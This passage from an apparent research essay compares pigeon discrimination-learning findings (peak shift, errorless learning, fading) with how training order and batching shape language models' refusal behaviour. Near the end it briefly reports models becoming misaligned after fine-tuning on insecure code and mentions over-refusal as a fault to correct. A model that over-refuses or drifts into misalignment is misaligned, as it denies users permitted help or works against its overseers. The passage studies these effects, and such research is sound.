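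People who follow rules are a better comparison for language models than pigeons, at least when the refusal policy is easy to state. This weakens the prediction of an outward peak, but not the predictions about close harmless prompts or contrasts on both sides.

Gupta and Tanwisuth's results for system prompts suggest that a model can have access to a rule without using it well. Networks may also differ in how abstractly they solve a task. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies small networks that judge whether two things are the same, and places their behaviour on a range from conceptual to perceptual, an idea taken from comparative psychology. A language model could apply a rule to familiar kinds of request and rely on surface similarity for unfamiliar ones, much as people in Lee and Livesey's study showed a peak shift when their rule stopped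 working.

### Errors without aversion

Terrace thought that unrewarded errors make S− unpleasant and that this aversion causes the peak shift. A gradient update changes the probability of an answer, and nobody has identified anything in it that corresponds to a bird turning away from the key. If Terrace was right, there is no aversion to prevent in a language model, and we lose the main reason to expect that fading in borderline prompts reduces exaggeration.

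But aversion may not be necessary. In *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2007) show that a simple network model of associative learning can reproduce the effect of errorless learning on peak shift. They had developed the model to explain other findings rather than to fit this one. The prediction may therefore still hold for neural networks, but the simulation doesn't show that fading would help a model with billions of parameters trained on years of human writing.

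Fading also changes which stimuli the animal sees, not only their order. Terrace's errorless birds saw dim and brief versions of the green key that conventionally trained birds never saw. Rearranging the same prompts leaves out this part of the procedure. To copy it, a developer would have to write weaker versions of the borderline prompts, and any benefit could then come from the extra examples rather than from the order.

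The prediction that fading makes later revision harder is even weaker for supervised training, because supervised training supplies the new answer, while Marsh and Johnson's pigeons had to discover it by pecking. Dawson and Gupta report from their earlier work that perceptrons adjusted quickly when the probability of reward changed partway through training.

### Batches and later training

Animals in these experiments encounter stimuli one at a time, while developers usually calculate each update to a network from a batch of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, used 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which gave only 43 updates. The examples within a batch have no order, because the weights don't change until the whole batch has been processed.

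If a developer alternates harmful and harmless prompts with this batch size, every batch contains 64 of each. If the developer shuffles them instead, most batches contain between 58 and 70 harmful prompts. The two orders are then almost the same training, so we can learn little about order by comparing them. Sorting the data into long blocks still makes a difference, and so does fading, because the mixture can change gradually from one batch to the next. The predictions about order can therefore apply only to changes slow enough to remain after averaging over each batch.

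Later training can also overwrite what a network learned earlier. Rustom and colleagues trained their image network on clear photographs of animals and photographs of camouflaged animals, in both orders.

| Training | Accuracy on clear animals | Accuracy on camouflaged animals |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.3% | 52.1% |
| Camouflaged only | 71.5% | 59.2% |
| Clear, then camouflaged | 79.6% | 64.9% |
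| Camouflaged, then clear | 84.2% | 62.1% |

In the second and third rows, starting with clear pictures improved accuracy on camouflaged ones by nearly six percentage points. That comparison alone doesn't establish an easy-to-hard effect, because the reverse order gave half of that improvement, and both two-stage networks had more pictures and more training than the network that saw only camouflage. Each order did best on the kind of picture that came last. Rustom and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which training on new data gradually erodes what the network learned from the old. Chance may also have contributed, since the differences between the two orders are small and the test sets had only about 360 clear and 550 camouflaged pictures.

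Forgetting can be useful when the earlier training was harmful. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples can restore its alignment, even when the examples don't match the task and subject of the original bad data. A developer might therefore correct over-refusal without finding every example that caused it. But forgetting can also erode good behaviour. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment during training on insecure code, though they also had more alignment to lose.

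Forgetting weakens any prediction that depends on training order having a lasting effect, including the predictions about fading and about starting with clear cases. Most animal experiments tested the animals soon after training, but a language model may go through several more stages of training before anyone uses it. Researchers therefore need to repeat their tests after all training is finished.
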